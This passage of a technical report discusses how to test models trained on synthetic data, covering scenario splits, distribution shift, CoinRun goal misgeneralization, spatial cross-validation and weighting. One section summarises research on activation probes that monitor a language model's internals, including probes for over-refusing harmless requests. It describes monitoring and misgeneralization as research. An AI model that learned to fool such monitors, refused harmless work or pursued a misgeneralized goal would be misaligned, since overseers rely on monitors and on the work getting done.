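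In *ReasonSTL* (2026), Ye, Li and colleagues trained a small language model to translate engineering requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the altitude must exceed 3,048 metres within half an hour". A program and a language model generated 28,880 examples in English and Chinese from templates. The examples cover 33 scenarios, such as lane keeping and battery management, in six engineering domains.

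Ye and colleagues describe three kinds of test. The standard split is random. The scenario-aware split holds out some scenarios from every domain, so it tests new applications within familiar fields. For the third test, people wrote about 200 requirements without using the templates, which removes the generator's habits of phrasing as well. The main results don't separate the scenario-aware split from the standard one, so they don't show how much accuracy the model loses on new scenarios. They do include the hand-written set:

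| Model | Benchmark, English | Benchmark, Chinese | Hand-written set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL, trained on the benchmark | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The two general models had no training on the benchmark, so they can serve as a control for difficulty. Their scores rose sharply on the requirements without templates, which suggests that these were easier and that ReasonSTL's score alone may not reveal a loss in performance. ReasonSTL's lead over Claude shrank from at least 20 points to one. With 200 requirements, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance.

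Much of ReasonSTL's lead probably came from learning the benchmark's notation, because the automatic score requires a close match to the reference formula. When people instead judged whether 100 answers per language had the right meaning, ReasonSTL scored 0.53 in English and 0.51 in Chinese, and Claude scored 0.53 and 0.49.

### Reading the drop and the worst scenario

The size of a performance drop depends on the measure. In the example with class C and class D roads, the error of the model trained on classes A to C rises from 100 to 260 newtons, but its R^2 falls only from 0.96 to 0.93 because the loads vary twice as much on class D. If every acceleration and load doubled and the model's predictions doubled with them, the error would double and R^2 wouldn't change. The error in newtons matters if the car's parts must withstand a certain force, while R^2 is better for judging whether the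 learned relation still holds.

A drop in performance may also come from a consistent bias in the predictions. When Li and colleagues left out hydrogen, ALIGNN predicted formation energies for hydrogen compounds that were consistently too high. R^2 was poor, but the correlation between predicted and true energies was still 0.7, and for oxygen it was 0.9. Such a model can still rank materials, and a linear correction might remove much of the error. Reporting the average signed error and the correlation alongside R^2 would reveal this.

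An average can hide a scenario in which the model fails completely, so the developer should also report the worst score, particularly if a failure would be dangerous. The worst score is harder to interpret than the average because it depends on how many scenarios the developer tests. Suppose all roads come from the same distribution and the model's errors on them are normally distributed. The expected error on the worst of 5 roads is about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and on the worst of 50 it is about 2.2. The developer should therefore compare the worst out-of-distribution road with the worst of an equal number of control roads. With a generator, the developer can also simulate new roads under the settings that produced the worst score. If the model does much better on the new roads, the original result was partly bad luck.

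### Whether in-distribution scores predict out-of-distribution ones

If models with better in-distribution scores were always better under a shift, developers could choose between them without out-of-distribution data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined this by plotting the in-distribution accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models against their accuracy on shifted data. They used a probit scale, which stretches the values near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line.

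| Training data | Shifted test data | R^2 of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | A newly collected version of the test set | 0.997 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Computer-rendered objects | Different lighting and textures | 0.975 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | The same photographs with random noise | 0.44 |

The rendered objects are the closest to this report's subject, though their line is based on only 39 models. Such lines usually lay below the line of equal accuracy, so better models still lost accuracy under the shift.

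Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Two classes of data points have means μ and -μ, and the points scatter around each mean with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ|θ|)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift multiplies the mean by α and the scatter by γ, and moves the mean by β in a random direction Δ. The accuracy becomes

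Φ( (α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ|θ|) ).

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is close to zero. What remains is

probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(original accuracy).

All linear classifiers therefore lie near the same line. If α/γ = 0.7, an accuracy of 90% falls to about 82%, and an accuracy of 99% falls to about 95%.

The derivation also shows when the line should fail. The shift must not depend on the models, so the result doesn't cover a test built around a model's weaknesses. The scatter must also keep its shape. Random noise changes that shape, and when Miller and colleagues replaced it with noise that had the same correlations as the photographs, R^2 rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

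The largest exception in Miller and colleagues' study was Camelyon17, a set of recorded microscope images in which models look for tumour tissue. Models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals were between about 50% and 95% accurate on images from a new one. Miller and colleagues suspected that similar images from the same slide or hospital contribute to this variation. In an experiment with altered copies of photographs, reducing the number of distinct test images increased the variation more than reducing the number of distinct training images did. Too few independent test scenarios can therefore obscure a real relation between accuracy on familiar and unseen conditions.

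Later work found cases where the relation is reversed. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues took ten networks for Camelyon17 and retrained only their final layers for different lengths of time. For nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate on familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate on the new one. This pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted all the networks together and kept only one training length, which may explain why earlier studies missed it. They also found inverse relations, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets.

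An inverse relation can arise when a feature that helps in training is misleading in the test. Suppose the simulated car always drives slowly on rough roads and fast on smooth ones. Low speed then predicts high loads, and a model that relies on it will score well on new draws. In a recombination test with slow driving on smooth roads, the model will overestimate loads, and the more it relies on speed, the worse it will do.

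The choice of score can also affect which version of a model a test selects. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) follows one model through its training, using perplexity, which is high when the model gives the correct answers a low probability. On in-distribution data, the paper reports a correlation of -0.94 between perplexity and performance, so either score would select much the same version. Out of distribution, the version with the highest accuracy had one of the worst perplexities, because its greater confidence meant that its remaining mistakes raised perplexity more.

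In the materials tests, models ranked in nearly the same order on new crystal symmetries as they did in-distribution. But when Li and colleagues left out hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen, a random forest, one of the weakest models in-distribution, came first or second. In-distribution scores seem to be a fair guide when most test data lie within the training region, but a much poorer one otherwise.

Developers who need a model to work under a distribution shift should include shifted scenarios in both validation and the final test, with a different shift in each. For example, they could use roads with potholes to choose between load estimators and reserve roads with kerbs for the final test. If they use potholes for both, even with newly simulated roads, the final score measures performance on a condition they already used to select the model.

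## What training on more scenarios changes compared with more samples

A developer who wants better predictions on new roads can simulate more roads (breadth) or longer drives on the roads already in the training set (density). Only a test on held-out roads can show which works better. With a random sample split, longer drives raise the test score whether or not they improve predictions on new roads.

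### What breadth and density can each reduce

Consider again the model that predicts the mean of all its training windows. On a new road, part of its expected squared error, s_u^2 + s_e^2, remains however much training data there is. The rest is

excess error = s_u^2/G + s_e^2/(Gm),

for G training roads with m windows each. More windows per road lower only the second term, which comes from noise. More roads lower both terms. If the total number of windows N = Gm stays the same, so does the noise term, and only the number of roads matters.

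On a random sample split, predicting a road's own average gives an error of s_e^2 (1 + 1/m), which does not depend on G. The table uses the earlier values, s_u^2 = 3 and s_e^2 = 1.

| Training data | Total windows | Error on known roads (road average) | Excess error on new roads (overall mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 roads, 50 windows each | 1,000 | 1.020 | 0.151 |
| 20 roads, 500 windows each | 10,000 | 1.002 | 0.150 |
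| 200 roads, 5 windows each | 1,000 | 1.200 | 0.016 |

Taking ten times as many windows from the same 20 roads hardly changes the error on new roads. Spreading the original 1,000 windows over 200 roads removes about nine tenths of the excess error, yet that dataset would rank last under a random sample split.

The excess is small next to the total error of about 4 because this model estimates a single number. A model that learns p relations between roads, such as how the load rises with roughness, has roughly p times as much excess if p is well below G. Here s_u^2 is the variance between roads that those relations don't explain. Density is more useful for relations that show up within one road. For example, a long drive over a single rough road contains hundreds of examples of how a sharp jolt affects the load.

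### Game levels

The early evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to earn a reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game that generates each level from a seed. The agent starts at the left end, must avoid obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the right end.

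Each agent trained on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, and was then tested on new levels from the same generator. Every agent played for 256 million time steps, so those with more levels had less practice on each. The table shows the percentage of levels that agents completed with a small network and with a deeper one.

| Training levels | Steps per level | Training levels, deeper network | New levels, deeper network | New levels, small network |
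|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,560,000 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| 1,000 | 256,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 64,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 78.4 |
| 16,000 | 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 87.6 |
| Unlimited | about 130 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 90.0 |

When the number of training levels increased from 100 to 16,000, the deeper network's score fell by about one point on the training levels and rose by 31 points on new ones. Testing only on the training levels would have made 100 levels look like the best choice.

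The number of training levels an agent needs depends on the model and the game. After training on 4,000 levels, the deeper network did only 2 points worse on new levels than on familiar ones. The small network did 12 points worse after training on 4,000 levels and needed 16,000 to bring the gap below 2 points. In a maze game, the deeper network with added memory still had a gap of 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes and needed 64,000 to reduce it to about 1 point.

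*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games, with CoinRun as the first. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game and found that closing the gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many of the games, the score on the training levels also rose once the training set was large enough, probably because the range of levels acts as a curriculum. The simple formula for known roads doesn't account for this benefit, because it assumes that a model learns about each road separately.

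A small gap between scores on training levels and new levels may only mean that the agent plays badly on both. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore compared agents with random play on the same levels. In heist, a Procgen maze game, agents trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps averaged 4.4 points on those levels and 2.9 on new ones. Random play averaged 3.5 and 3.2. In longer runs of 25 million steps, the agents averaged 6.9 on the training levels but only 3.0 on new levels, still no better than random play. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so training length wasn't the only difference. Even so, the result is consistent with the idea that extra practice on the same levels mostly teaches an agent about those levels.

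### A factor that never varies

Thousands of levels cannot teach an agent about something the generator never changes. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end, so reaching the coin and running to the right earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels, then tested them with the coin in a random place. The agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

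Training on more levels of the same kind does not solve this problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.1% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. It may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

A little variation in the right factor helps much more. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level handled coins placed anywhere in it.

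Developers should count how many different values a dataset covers for each factor separately. A dataset of 10,000 random road profiles, all driven at 20 metres per second, has 10,000 samples of road bumps but only one speed.

### A hundred thousand radio environments

A more recent experiment shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of training on more scenarios. In *CHANNELS4WORLD*, Jang, Moon and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 outdoor scenes, each a 500-metre square of buildings with 32 base stations and 16,384 possible positions for a phone. A simulator traced the radio paths between the base stations and the phone positions. They used 90,000 whole scenes for training and the other 10,000 for testing.

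The model's task is to locate phones. For one base station, it first receives 192 example links, each with its radio paths and the phone's true position. It then predicts the positions of other phones from the direction and delay of their paths. For a reflected path, the answer depends on where the walls are, which the model can infer only from the examples. One base station and its links form an episode, and a scene supplies up to 32 episodes.

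Jang and colleagues trained models on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 90,000 scenes, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones. Every model processed 11.52 million episodes in its first 60,000 training steps, so models with fewer scenes trained on each one more often. The score is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density the model gives to the phone's true position. Lower is better, and a drop of 0.7 means the density typically doubles. The scores below are for 5,000 held-out scenes.

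| Training scenes | Episodes processed per scene by 60,000 steps | Score at 60,000 steps | Score at 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 115,200 | 54.04 | not continued |
| 1,000 | 11,520 | 7.99 | 8.04 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 7.57 | 7.20 |
| 90,000 | 128 | 7.62 | 7.18 |

The 100-scene model reached its best score, 11.27, after 8,000 steps and then got much worse. At 60,000 steps, the models trained on the two largest sets were about 0.4 ahead of the 1,000-scene model. By 100,000 steps their lead had doubled, because they were still improving after the 1,000-scene model had stopped. A comparison that stops early can therefore understate the benefit of training on more scenes. Going from 10,000 to 90,000 scenes made almost no difference at either step count.

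The larger sets also contain more distinct episodes, so their advantage may not come from the number of scenes. Jang and colleagues tested this with two training sets of 32,000 episodes each. One had 1,000 scenes with 32 base stations each, and the other had 32,000 scenes with one base station each. Having 32 times as many scenes brought almost no benefit. The 32,000-scene set scored 0.01 worse at 60,000 steps and 0.03 better at 100,000.

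Under the variance model, this would happen if episodes from the same scene were nearly independent for this task. That is plausible because base stations in different parts of a scene have different buildings around them. However, Jang and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, and the control also changed how many base stations the model saw per scene. They conclude that scene count alone does not explain the gains in the main experiment. For a developer using this generator, adding base stations to existing scenes may be an easier alternative to generating new scenes, at least up to 32 base stations per scene.

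Giving the model more examples from the test scene improved its score more than adding training scenes did. With 192 example links from a test scene instead of 32, the 90,000-scene model's score improved from 8.96 to 7.18, about twice the gain from increasing the training set from 1,000 to 90,000 scenes. However, all the models had trained with 192 links, which may make results with fewer links look worse. With examples from a different scene of the same type, the score was 20.30.

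### Fixed budgets for training language models

Two studies of language models held the total amount of training data fixed and varied how it was divided between scenarios and samples. In the first, *When Does Generating More Help?*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model answer mathematics and physics questions, then trained a smaller model on the correct answers. Each question is a scenario, and each answer is a sample. They compared the full pool of about 2,000 questions per subject with random halves and quarters of it, using more answers per question in the smaller sets to keep the total the same.

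In physics, the full pool gave the best accuracy on new questions at every budget. In mathematics, the full pool and the quarter were about equal at small budgets, but the full pool did better at large ones. The formula for the excess error may explain the change. The noise term s_e^2/N is the same for every way of dividing N samples, and when N is small it can be large enough to hide the differences in s_u^2/G. As N grows, the noise term shrinks but those differences remain.

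Guo and colleagues also had the stronger model write new questions based on the existing ones. For the same total number of examples, training on these questions worked less well than training on more answers to the original questions. Because the new questions were derived from the originals, they probably added less breadth than the same number of independently written questions would have.

In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models to complete tasks with software tools, such as returning an item in a shopping app. They generated 64 apps and varied the number of apps and the number of tasks per app while keeping the total fixed. The test tasks came from other benchmarks with different tools. Adding apps instead of more tasks for the same apps helped more as the budget grew. A formula that included the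 mix of apps, tasks and databases predicted the scores of the largest training runs with an average error of 0.029 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.171 for a formula based only on the number of tasks.

Adding more scenarios can also hurt performance if they have little in common. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, collected 200 kinds of interactive task that a model has to solve from images. When they added more kinds to the training set but kept the amount of computing fixed, performance fluctuated and sometimes fell. In a smaller comparison, one model trained on a mixture of tasks averaged 43.2, while separate models for each task averaged 48.4. Updates that improved one task sometimes worked against another. Training on 30 kinds, chosen to cover many abilities with few such conflicts, could outperform training on all 200.

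The variance model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that the same relations hold in every scenario. That assumption fits simulated roads much better than it fits a collection of unrelated puzzles.

### How far one kind of conversation covers another

How much a new kind of scenario helps depends on how much a model can already learn about it from the other scenarios. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured this for activation probes, which are small classifiers that monitor a language model by reading its internal activations. Developers usually train these probes on conversations that another language model has written.

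Checkervarty trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each of these three tasks covers four to six kinds of conversation, such as doctor–patient dialogues and clinical documents for high-stakes situations. In the terms used for the road data, each kind is a scenario and each conversation is a sample.

The score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases the probe flags against the share of negative cases it flags, at every alarm threshold. The area equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. For example, if two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect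 probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

To measure transfer, Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind of conversation and tested it on the other kinds. The table gives medians for generated training data. The half-gain size is the number of training conversations needed to get half of the total improvement in AUROC.

| | High-stakes | Harmful reply | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
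| Kinds of conversation | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Transfer AUROC | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Half-gain size, training only on the tested kind | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size, training on all kinds mixed | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the gain left after removing the tested kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |

For all three purposes, a probe needs roughly 7 to 11 conversations to learn one kind of conversation, but the purposes differ in how much learning one kind helps with the others. A probe that has learned to recognise high stakes in one kind recognises them almost perfectly in the rest, so any high-stakes conversation is useful training data. For instruction following, a reply can fail by refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document or answering the previous question again, and examples of one failure are of limited help with another. The order was the same for recorded conversations.

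Describing all the kinds of conversation to the language model that writes the data also helped most with instruction following, where it raised the average AUROC from about 0.71 to 0.84 with 590 conversations. The gain was about 0.06 for high-stakes situations and almost nothing for harmful replies. The descriptions came from the evaluation sets, so the extra variety was also relevant to what those sets test.

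### Measuring transfer before spending the budget

These results suggest measuring transfer between kinds of scenario on a small pilot before generating the full dataset:

1. List the kinds of scenario that the model will meet, such as road classes, speeds or types of conversation.
2. Generate a small batch of each kind, and keep all of it separate from the final test set.
3. Train a model on each kind and test it on every other kind.
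4. Compare each result with that of a model trained on the same amount of data from the tested kind.

If a model trained on another kind of scenario does about as well as one trained on the tested kind, the two kinds largely substitute for each other, and the developer can generate whichever is cheaper. If it does much worse, the training set needs samples of the tested kind. A model trained on rough roads may work on smooth ones even if the reverse fails, so the developer should test both directions.

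Checkervarty turns transfer into a rough estimate of the amount of data needed. With K kinds and a transfer AUROC of T,

R = 1 + 2(K - 1)(1 - T),

where R is how many times more samples a mixed dataset needs than a dataset of only the tested kind. If transfer is perfect, T = 1 and R = 1. If it is no better than chance, T = 0.5 and R = K, because only one sample in K is useful. The formula is a straight line between these two points.

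For high-stakes situations, the estimate is 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.02, or about 1.1, and the measured median across kinds was 1.3. For instruction following, it is 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3.0, less than half the measured 6.3. On generated data, the estimate was within a factor of two for 8 of the 13 kinds that Checkervarty could check. It is accurate enough to show that one purpose needs several times as much data as another, but too rough to determine exactly how much data each needs.

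A pilot covers only the kinds of scenario that the developer has listed. In CoinRun, a transfer test between easy and hard levels would have shown no problem, since the coin was at the right end in both. The developer should check whether each factor that the generator holds constant will also stay constant in use and, if not, vary it in at least a small share of the training scenarios.

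## When holding out whole scenarios gives the wrong estimate

A scenario split estimates a model's error on new scenarios, but some models will only be used on scenarios from their training data. Even when a model will be used on new scenarios, holding out whole scenarios can make the test harder than the real task, or give the test a different mix of conditions from the one in actual use.

### Models that stay in familiar scenarios

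The engineers at the proving ground will drive only on their 25 tracks. Their estimator could combine the general relation between acceleration and load with what it has learned about each track. A scenario split would put its expected squared error at about 2.05, twice the 1.025 that the engineers would get. They might then reject an estimator that is good enough, or pay for data from tracks they will never use.

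A random sample split isn't always right for the engineers either. It suits filling in missing seconds, but if they want to predict the loads on next month's drives, they will have no training windows from those drives. The test set should then contain whole drives, and the training set should contain other drives on the same tracks. Similarly, for a model that follows one patient's illness over time, Saeb and colleagues recommend splitting that patient's records by date, since a random split lets the model use later records to predict earlier ones.

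Holding out whole participants would make no sense for a model designed for one person. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a review of research with phones and wearables, describes a study that built and tested a separate model for each participant.

A model that engineers recalibrate at each new site falls between the two cases. Suppose they record the true load for the first c seconds on a new road, and the estimator then predicts the average of those c values. If the noise in different windows is independent, the expected squared error on the rest of the road is

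s_e^2 (1 + 1/c) = 1 + 1/c.

Ten seconds of calibration give an error of 1.10, while one second gives 2.0, barely better than the 2.05 without calibration. To test such a model, the developer holds out whole roads, calibrates the model on the first ten windows of each and scores it on the other 40. Jang and colleagues tested their phone-locating model similarly, with example links from each new scene.

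The geographic split that Poh and colleagues made for NAVSIM suits self-driving software for a car that has to drive through unfamiliar districts. The original split may match the task better for a self-driving taxi service that covers only streets it has already recorded.

### New patients or new records

The best-known argument over grouped splits in medicine began when Saeb and colleagues compared splitting by record with splitting by person. Besides their simulation, they used 10,299 windows of phone-sensor recordings from 30 people doing six activities. When they split the records at random, a random forest had an error of about 2%, however many people or folds they used. When they split by person, the error was 27% with two people and two folds. With all 30 people, it fell to 9% with two folds and about 7% with 30 folds.

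They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to make clinical predictions and found that 28 had split by record. The median reported error was 5.6% in those papers and 13.0% in the papers that split by person. The papers covered different diseases and methods, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Max Little replied in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* that splitting by person can mislead too. His main argument uses a different model of the data, in which each record is an independent draw from a mixture of clusters, one per person. Records from one person resemble each other, but no record depends on any other. A random split then gives training and test sets with the same distribution, as cross-validation theory requires. Splitting by person gives them different distributions, so the error estimate can stay wrong however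 much data there is.

Little supported this with speech recordings of people with Parkinson's disease. For one feature, every person's values had a significantly different distribution from everyone else's. Yet successive recordings of the same person were almost uncorrelated, with an average absolute correlation of 0.06.

The mixture argument is sound for new records from the same people, but not for new patients. With a fixed set of clusters, the next record comes from someone already in the data, whereas a new patient adds a new one. The low correlation doesn't rule out a person effect, because it measures variation around each person's own average. In the road example, the noise in successive windows is also uncorrelated, but the intraclass correlation of the peak loads is 0.75.

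Little's second objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that removing a person may remove part of the pattern the model needs to learn, so the models in cross-validation underfit and their errors are too high. Saeb and colleagues' results show a similar effect. The error was 9% with two folds, where each model trained on 15 people, and 7% with 30 folds. A model trained on all 30 people would probably do at least as well as the 7%.

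The effect can be much larger when a synthetic dataset has few scenarios. For example, a dataset might have five roads, one from each roughness class. Holding out the class E road leaves classes A to D for training, so a model that copies the most similar road would predict about half the correct variation in load. But the final model trains on all five roads, so it won't need to extrapolate in this way when it is used on another class E road. Simulating several roads per class prevents this problem, as does leaving out fewer roads at a time if each class has at least two.

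Gaël Varoquaux, another reviewer, agreed that models may underfit but argued that the intended use should determine whether one person's data can be in both the training and test sets.

In their reply, Saeb and colleagues argued that if a study recruits people at random from the target population, a person left out of training can stand in for a new patient. Simulated roads meet this condition by construction. Saeb and colleagues conceded that even a split by person can be too optimistic, since developers who have seen all the data may tune the model to it, but they still advised against random splits for diagnosis.

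Little suggested running both splits and, if the scores differ unexpectedly, looking for the cause. Changing the split does not remove a misleading feature from the data. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, for example, a model can diagnose by age and still score well on people it has never seen.

### Maps of forest biomass

Ecologists have had a similar dispute about how to test the models they use to make maps. They measure something at a limited number of places, train a model to predict it from satellite and climate data, and apply the model to every square of a map. Nearby places tend to be alike (spatial autocorrelation). Roberts and colleagues criticised random cross-validation in 2017 for ignoring this similarity, according to *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026). The usual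 alternative is to divide the area into blocks and hold out whole blocks.

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) trained a random forest on 28,225 one-kilometre squares of forest in central Africa to predict biomass, the weight of living trees above ground. Random ten-fold cross-validation gave an R^2 of 0.53 and an error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare. When they grouped the squares into 44 clusters and held out whole clusters, R^2 fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes. Always predicting the mean gave an error of 82 tonnes.

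They also tested single squares after removing all training squares within a chosen distance of each one. R^2 was 0.50 with no squares removed, about 0.15 at 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km. To avoid forcing the model to extrapolate, they discarded test squares whose satellite and climate values lay outside the range of the remaining training data. A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well at every distance, so the satellite and climate data added little beyond location.

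In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, 928 by 1,642 km, as the truth. They drew 500 training points, trained a random forest and compared each cross-validation estimate with the model's actual error over the whole map. They did this 500 times for each of three ways of placing the points.

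Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the points were on a regular grid or scattered at random, but too optimistic when they were clustered. Holding out spatial clusters was too pessimistic in all three cases, and removing every training point within 350 km of the test point severely overstated the error.

A rough calculation explains why. With 500 training points scattered at random over this area, a place on the map is on average about 28 km from the nearest one. In random ten-fold cross-validation, a test point is on average about 29 km from the nearest of the 450 remaining points, so the test is about as hard as the real task. The 350 km exclusion zone makes the test far harder. In Ploton and colleagues' data, by contrast, the training squares lie in dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, so a randomly chosen test square usually has close neighbours in the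 training set, but much of the map does not.

*Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022), a later study by the same four researchers and a colleague, supports this explanation. They sampled maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe in five ways, 100 times each. One way copied the pattern of Ploton and colleagues' African squares. With that pattern, holding out spatial blocks gave the estimates closest to the true accuracy, while the other methods were mostly far too optimistic. With evenly or randomly spread points, holding out blocks underestimated accuracy so much that the range of estimates over the 100 samples never included the true value.

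Wadoux and colleagues would prefer to skip cross-validation and draw new test locations at random from the whole map. The average error at those locations is an unbiased estimate of the map's error, even if some of them are next to training points. Ecologists often can't collect such a sample, but developers with a generator can usually produce one by simulating test scenarios in the proportions expected in use.

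### Matching the distance met in use

When new test data are not available, the developer can choose a split that makes the test about as hard as the real task. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, do this by comparing two sets of distances. The first contains the distance from each place on the map to its nearest training point. The second contains the distance from each test point in cross-validation to its nearest point in the training folds. If F_use(r) and F_cv(r) are the shares of these distances that are at most r, the mismatch is

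W = the integral of |F_cv(r) - F_use(r)| over all distances r.

The method then works as follows:

1. Test whether the training points are clustered compared with the places on the map. If not, use random folds.
2. If they are, group the training points into q clusters by location, for up to 100 values of q between the number of folds and the number of points.
3. For each q, merge the clusters into the required number of folds and compute W.
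4. Use the folds with the smallest W.

A few large clusters give long distances between training and test data, as in a scenario split, while many small clusters approach a random split. The method can therefore produce splits anywhere between the two.

For example, suppose a planner trains on scenes from some of the streets in a simulated city and will drive on all of them. The developer picks five places in the city at random and measures how far each is from the nearest training scene, then does the same for five test scenes under each of three splits. Because both lists have the same length, W for each split is the average difference between its sorted distances and the city's.

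| | Distances to the nearest training scene (metres) | W (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Places where the planner will drive | 20, 30, 40, 60, 100 | |
| Random scenes held out | 10, 10, 20, 20, 30 | 32 |
| Single streets held out | 20, 30, 50, 60, 90 | 4 |
| Whole districts held out | 200, 300, 500, 700, 900 | 470 |

Holding out single streets is the best match. Holding out whole districts would be right for a planner that has to work in districts it has no training data from.

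Linnenbrink and colleagues tested the method on an artificial variable over the Iberian Peninsula, with 100 training points in each of five patterns from regular to strongly clustered. The matched folds gave reasonably accurate error estimates for all five. Random folds gave poor estimates for clustered points, and spatial folds mostly overstated the error. In a second simulation, W explained at least 60% of the variation in how far the estimates were from the true error, so a large W is a useful sign that an estimate may be inaccurate.

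No split, even a matched one, can reproduce conditions that are missing from the data. Linnenbrink and colleagues (2026) repeated the Amazon simulation and added a case in which all the training points lay outside the region to predict. In that case, every kind of cross-validation, including the matched folds, was too optimistic. They recommend restricting both the predictions and the accuracy claim to places whose satellite and climate values are about as close to the training data as those of the test points were.

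Distance on a map is often meaningless for synthetic scenarios, so the developer needs a measure based on the windows or images. *Refnd* applies the same idea to molecules, setting its similarity threshold from a sample of the intended cases. The quality of the match depends on the measure, because two roads can have similar average features and still differ in the bumps that cause the largest errors.

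### Weighting scenarios by expected use

The developer chose to simulate five roads from each roughness class, but customers don't spend a fifth of their time on each. If the developer knows roughly how they drive, weights can correct the average. For a road s in class k, the weight is the share of class k in use divided by its share in the test set:

w_s = p_use(k) / p_test(k),

weighted error = (the sum of w_s × L_s) / (the sum of w_s),

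where L_s is the average loss on road s. The table uses illustrative errors and two groups of customers.

| Class | Average squared error | Share of test roads | Share of driving, family cars | Weight, family cars | Share of driving, forestry vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 20% | 30% | 1.50 | 5% |
| B | 1.0 | 20% | 45% | 2.25 | 10% |
| C | 1.6 | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 25% |
| D | 2.6 | 20% | 4% | 0.20 | 35% |
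| E | 4.3 | 20% | 1% | 0.05 | 25% |

The unweighted error is 2.06. For family cars it is

0.30 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 1.0 + 0.20 × 1.6 + 0.04 × 2.6 + 0.01 × 4.3 = 1.16,

and for forestry vehicles it is 2.53. The model and its predictions are the same in all three cases.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few roads account for most of it. If the road averages vary equally in every class, the effective number of roads is (the sum of w_s)^2 / (the sum of w_s^2). For family cars this is 625/41.8, so the 25 test roads give about the same precision as 15 equally weighted roads. A developer with the generator can recover the lost precision by simulating more roads from classes A and B.

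The weights have to cover every factor that affects the error and differs between the test and use. If customers slow down on rough roads but the simulated car doesn't, weighting by roughness alone will still count fast drives over class E roads. The developer needs the share of each combination of speed and roughness, not separate shares for each factor.

Weighting cannot make up for a condition that has no test scenarios. If family cars also spend 2% of their time on class F roads, where the squared error might be 20, the true average is 0.98 × 1.16 + 0.02 × 20, or about 1.5. De Bruin and colleagues found the same limit on their maps when they weighted each test point in inverse proportion to the density of points around it. The weighting reduced the bias for moderately clustered points, but left a substantial bias for strongly clustered ones and did not help where the sample had large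 gaps.

The choice of weights can also change the result of an experiment. Nearly half of the drone flights that Shulman held out followed a trefoil path, so the average reflects that mixture. When Shulman repeated the main analysis on groups of flights with the same path type and speed, the midpoint of the interval for the effect of contamination moved from about -0.036 to -0.061 metres. The interval widened and still included zero.

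### Which split for which target

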